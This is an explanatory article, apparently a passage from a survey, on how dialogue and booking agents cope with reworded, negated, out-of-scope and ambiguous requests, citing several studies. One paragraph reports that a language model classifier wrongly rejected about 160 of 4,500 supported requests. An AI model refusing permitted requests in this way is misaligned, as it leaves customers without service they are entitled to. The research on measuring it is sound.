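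Scores that low are weak evidence, because a reply could change a lot without affecting them. The similarity between VHRED's replies before and after the input was altered is more telling. On a scale where 1 means the same reply, the similarity was 0.69 after negation and 0.71 after only swapping neighbouring words. Reversing the meaning therefore affected the reply about as much as swapping neighbouring words.

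In another test, two programs chatted to find the one entry that appeared on both of their private lists. They succeeded 94 percent of the time with normal messages and 95 percent of the time when random words replaced everything except the names. A booking system that relied only on names couldn't tell "to Cambridge" from "anywhere but Cambridge".

### How training for sameness can cause this

Suppose one user writes "Can I cancel my train to Cambridge?" and another writes "Can you cancel my train to Cambridge?" The first wants to know the rules, and the second wants the train cancelled. A paraphrasing program could easily turn the second question into the first, and if the copy kept its old label, it would train the model to cancel trains for people who were only asking about the rules.

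Logit pairing, which penalizes a model for scoring a sentence and its paraphrase differently, adds to the problem. If a program has paired these two requests as paraphrases, training pushes the model to score them alike, even if it previously handled both correctly.

Reworded copies of training requests may contribute to errors even when they are labelled correctly. If every training request containing "cancel" and "train" is a cancellation, a thousand rewordings of those requests won't teach the model to distinguish "I" from "you". It needs examples in which a small change in wording changes the correct action.

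Niu and Bansal couldn't simply add such examples, because nobody had written the right reply to the negated messages. They used a penalty that makes the old reply less likely:

penalty = max(0, 0.1 + log p(old reply, given the altered message) − log p(old reply, given the original))

The training penalty reaches zero once the old reply is about 10 percent more likely after the original message than after the altered one (e^0.1 = 1.105). This training lowered VHRED's score on negated messages from 6.06 to 5.01, as intended, and left its score on ordinary messages at about 6. But the model learned only what to avoid, and when people compared replies to 100 ordinary messages, they preferred the original model 41 percent of the time and the retrained one 34 percent.

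Developers of a booking system have an easier job, because they can write both versions of a request and give each its own label.

### Rewording that hides a bad request

Sometimes a system should do nothing in response to a request, and rewording can make those cases harder for it to recognize. *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury, 2026) tested this on requests from network operators. A typical request is to place a service on a machine with at least 4 processor cores and the lowest memory use. The model must turn this into a list of service targets that other software can enforce.

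Of the 716 requests, 521 were valid and 195 were not. The invalid ones were ambiguous, contradictory, garbled or asked for something the system doesn't measure, and the correct answer to each was an empty list. The researchers had a language model reword every request in three ways, which gave 2,148 rewordings:

- a politely wrapped version, with a sentence or two of background before and after the request
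- a restructured version, with the conditions in a different order
- a hurried list with typing errors and abbreviations

Each invalid request kept its defect. A person checked the rewordings of 100 requests and agreed with 95 percent.

The rewordings were tested on four small open-weight models, each with four kinds of prompt, for a total of 16 set-ups. Rewording lowered the share of invalid requests that the models rejected in 15 of the 16, by up to 18.8 points. The other set-up had rejected only 1.5 percent of invalid requests before rewording. F1 on valid requests fell in 14 set-ups, by at most 9.4 points.

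Examples in the prompt reduced the damage from rewording. With them, the three better models lost at most 2.5 points of F1 on valid requests, but their rejection scores still fell by 4.4 to 11.4 points. A developer who tested only valid requests would have concluded that rewording hardly mattered.

Different kinds of rewording also hid different defects. Polite phrasing around garbled fragments made them read like normal requests. Reordering and list formatting separated the two halves of a contradiction, so the models missed it more often. Even without rewording, a model that accepted an invalid request most often kept the one part it could read, a preferred location, and dropped the rest without comment.

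Ahmed and colleagues prompted the models without training them. Each task was a single request, so the models could not ask users what they meant, as a booking agent could. But like these models, a tool-calling agent turns free text into exact arguments, and its customers also wrap requests in background and pleasantries. A robustness test for such an agent should therefore include reworded requests that it should decline.

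### Recognising requests outside the service

A request is out of scope if it matches none of the intents the system supports. An ordinary intent classifier handles such requests badly because it must divide all its probability among the supported intents, so it may label "what's the weather in Leeds?" as a train enquiry.

One remedy is a threshold, under which the system rejects a request if no intent reaches, say, a probability of 0.7. Another is to add "out of scope" as an extra intent and train on examples of it. Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025), in *DROID*, did both. Some of their out-of-scope examples were questions about encyclopedia articles. They made the others by blending requests from two different intents, after a network had turned each request into a list of numbers:

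blend = θ × (numbers for one request) + (1 − θ) × (numbers for the other), with θ drawn at random between 0 and 1

A blend of "book a train" and "cancel a hotel" matches no real sentence, but it can train the system to reject inputs that fall between known intents.

To test this, they left some intents out of training and treated them as unsupported, along with 1,200 requests from outside. The table gives F1 for detecting unsupported requests when the system knew three quarters of the intents. (When it knew only a quarter, a program that rejected everything would have scored 89 on CLINC150, so those results are less informative.)

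| Method | Out-of-scope training examples? | CLINC150 | BANKING77 | Stack Overflow questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra intent only | yes | 79.6 | 59.9 | 45.2 |
| ADB, which learns a boundary around each intent | no | 84.9 | 67.3 | 74.1 |
| DROID | yes | 92.5 | 91.2 | 90.1 |

The older extra-intent method used the same two kinds of examples as DROID and still did worse than ADB, which used neither. Much of DROID's lead probably comes from how it represents sentences. On BANKING77, replacing a network trained on assistant requests with a general-purpose one lowered DROID's out-of-scope F1 from 90.5 to 83.8.

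The number of examples mattered less. Going from 100 to 500 of each kind raised out-of-scope F1 on the same data from 86.3 to 90.5, and gains levelled off at a few hundred. When only a fifth of the labelled requests were available, using 500 instead of 100 lowered F1 on the supported intents from 82.2 to 79.4. Rashwan and colleagues tested as few as ten examples of each kind but didn't test zero, so their results don't measure the examples' total effect.

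They also found blends more useful than large amounts of unrelated text. This makes sense because, as *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) reports, out-of-scope text is much harder to detect when it has the same style as supported text and differs only in meaning. A train-booking system therefore learns little from encyclopedia questions about how to handle "can I bring a bicycle?"

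*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) describes a way to get close out-of-scope examples without writing new requests. Each training request appears twice, once beside the three intents that a classifier ranks as most likely and once beside three wrong ones, labeled "out of scope". Because the request is the same both times, a language model trained on the pairs has to compare it with the listed intents.

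A large language model may not need training on out-of-scope examples. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Claude Haiku 4.5 received only the list of intents and caught 85.6 percent of 1,000 out-of-scope requests. RoBERTa, a smaller model trained with out-of-scope examples, caught 58.1 percent. But the published scores imply that Claude also wrongly rejected about 160 of the 4,500 supported requests, compared with about 11 for RoBERTa. Which model is better depends on how often customers ask for things the company doesn't offer.

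### Asking the user

If a user with two bookings writes "change my booking to Friday", training on rewordings cannot teach the system which booking they mean. It has to ask a question that distinguishes the two.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) trains agents to choose questions by how far the answer would clear up the user's intent. The usual measure is

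information gain = uncertainty before the question − expected uncertainty after the answer

If a user has four bookings and each is equally likely to be the one they mean, the uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two are for trains and two are for hotels, asking "train or hotel?" removes 1 bit. Asking for the booking reference removes both bits, provided the user has it available. A customer on a station platform may not, so the question with the highest information gain isn't always the best one.

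Training examples for ambiguous requests must remove some of the meaning that ordinary paraphrasing preserves. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), which deals with general chat, makes requests deliberately vague. It can remove the task while keeping every detail, for instance by changing "translate" to "process". In a booking system, the same method might turn "move my Cambridge train to Friday" into "about my Cambridge train, Friday". The system should then ask what the user wants, and a model that responds as if the request hadn't changed is over-stable.

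Bao and colleagues found that using a prompt to make agents ask questions five times as often had little effect on success. When a lost sentence contained an easily noticed identifier, such as an order number, their trained agent asked about it 76 percent of the time and closed 94 percent of those gaps. The identifiers that stayed missing explained only about one of the 12.7 points the agent lost with customers who left out information. Giving the agent a list of the missing booking fields recovered only 14 percent of the available gain. Extra reward for asking didn't help either, because it seldom changed which attempts the training favoured.

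### Warning signs partway through

Another approach is to watch for conversations that are going wrong. TRACER, by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, estimates after every turn how likely the whole conversation is to fail. It uses five signals from the dialogue state:

- how many slots have changed value at least twice
- what share of the required slots have a value
- how often the user has contradicted the recorded state
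- how fast new details have arrived over the last two turns
- how many domains, such as hotels or trains, have come up

A small network processes these signals in order, while RoBERTa processes the states written out as text. A final layer combines their outputs into a probability of failure, and training rewards correct warnings more when they come early.

On the tourist conversations in MultiWOZ, TRACER scored an AUC of 0.741 when given the correct dialogue states, and 0.617 with states produced by a language model, which is what a real system would have. AUC is the chance that TRACER rates a randomly chosen failing example as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

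Nourbakhsh and colleagues set the alarm threshold to limit false alarms. At that threshold, TRACER detected 54 percent of failing conversations, at turn 3.7 on average, and raised a false alarm in 14.1 percent of the others. About a fifth of the conversations failed, so roughly half of all alarms would have interrupted a user whose conversation was not failing. That may be acceptable if the alarm only triggers a short confirmation question, such as "You'd like the cheap hotel, is that right?", but less so if it transfers the user to a call centre.

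The researchers compared two ways of responding to an alarm. Fixed templates that restated the known details and asked for the missing ones scored better than a trained text generator, which wrote fluent sentences that seldom addressed the problem. The researchers did not send the messages to anyone, so it is unknown whether either method would repair a live conversation. Without retraining, the predictor scored 0.771 on one set of customer-service conversations but 0.494, no better than chance, on another collection.

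TRACER would probably miss many over-stable errors. If a system ignores the "don't" in a request, the recorded state stays complete and stable, and all five signals look normal. The TRACER paper reports that some failed conversations look coherent until the last turns.

### Recovering after a misunderstanding

ReIn (Reasoning Inception) helps an agent recover after a user's request has caused a problem. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) designed it for companies that can't retrain their agent or change its main instructions. Before the agent replies, a second language model checks the conversation against a list of known problems. If it finds one, it writes a short recovery plan and inserts it among the agent's reasoning steps. The agent then continues as usual.

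Under the plans, the agent should respond to an ambiguous request by filing an internal report and then completing the task, and to an unsupported one by transferring the user to a person. The test used 98 tau-bench tasks with six kinds of problem each, for a total of 588 conversation openings. In the ambiguous openings, the user makes an unclear request, the agent misreads it, and the user objects with something like "That's not what I meant."

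Without ReIn, the agents succeeded on almost none of the ambiguous requests and about 20 percent of the unsupported ones. ReIn raised success with every combination of models. It also helped with two kinds of problem that were not on its list: contradictory requests and requests about a different kind of service. In the retail tasks, it worked better than adding the recovery instructions to the agent's main prompt.

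The near-zero starting point is partly an artefact of the scoring. Success on ambiguous requests required filing the report, which the agent's original instructions never mentioned. In one published example, a customer asked to both keep and exchange a thermostat. The agent apologised and began to sort the matter out with the customer, which seems sensible, but this counted as a failure because it filed no report.

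Success with ReIn could also remain low. In one airline scenario with 27 tasks, three runs succeeded on 5, 7 and 7. The inserted plan worked only when it came with a function to call. When it was instead an instruction to begin the reply with an apology, the agent ignored it every time, apparently because models give text from tools less authority than their main instructions.

Every test conversation contained a problem, so it is unclear how often ReIn would interfere with an ordinary one. The smallest model tried as the second reader, with 3 billion parameters, missed some problems and helped less than the larger models.
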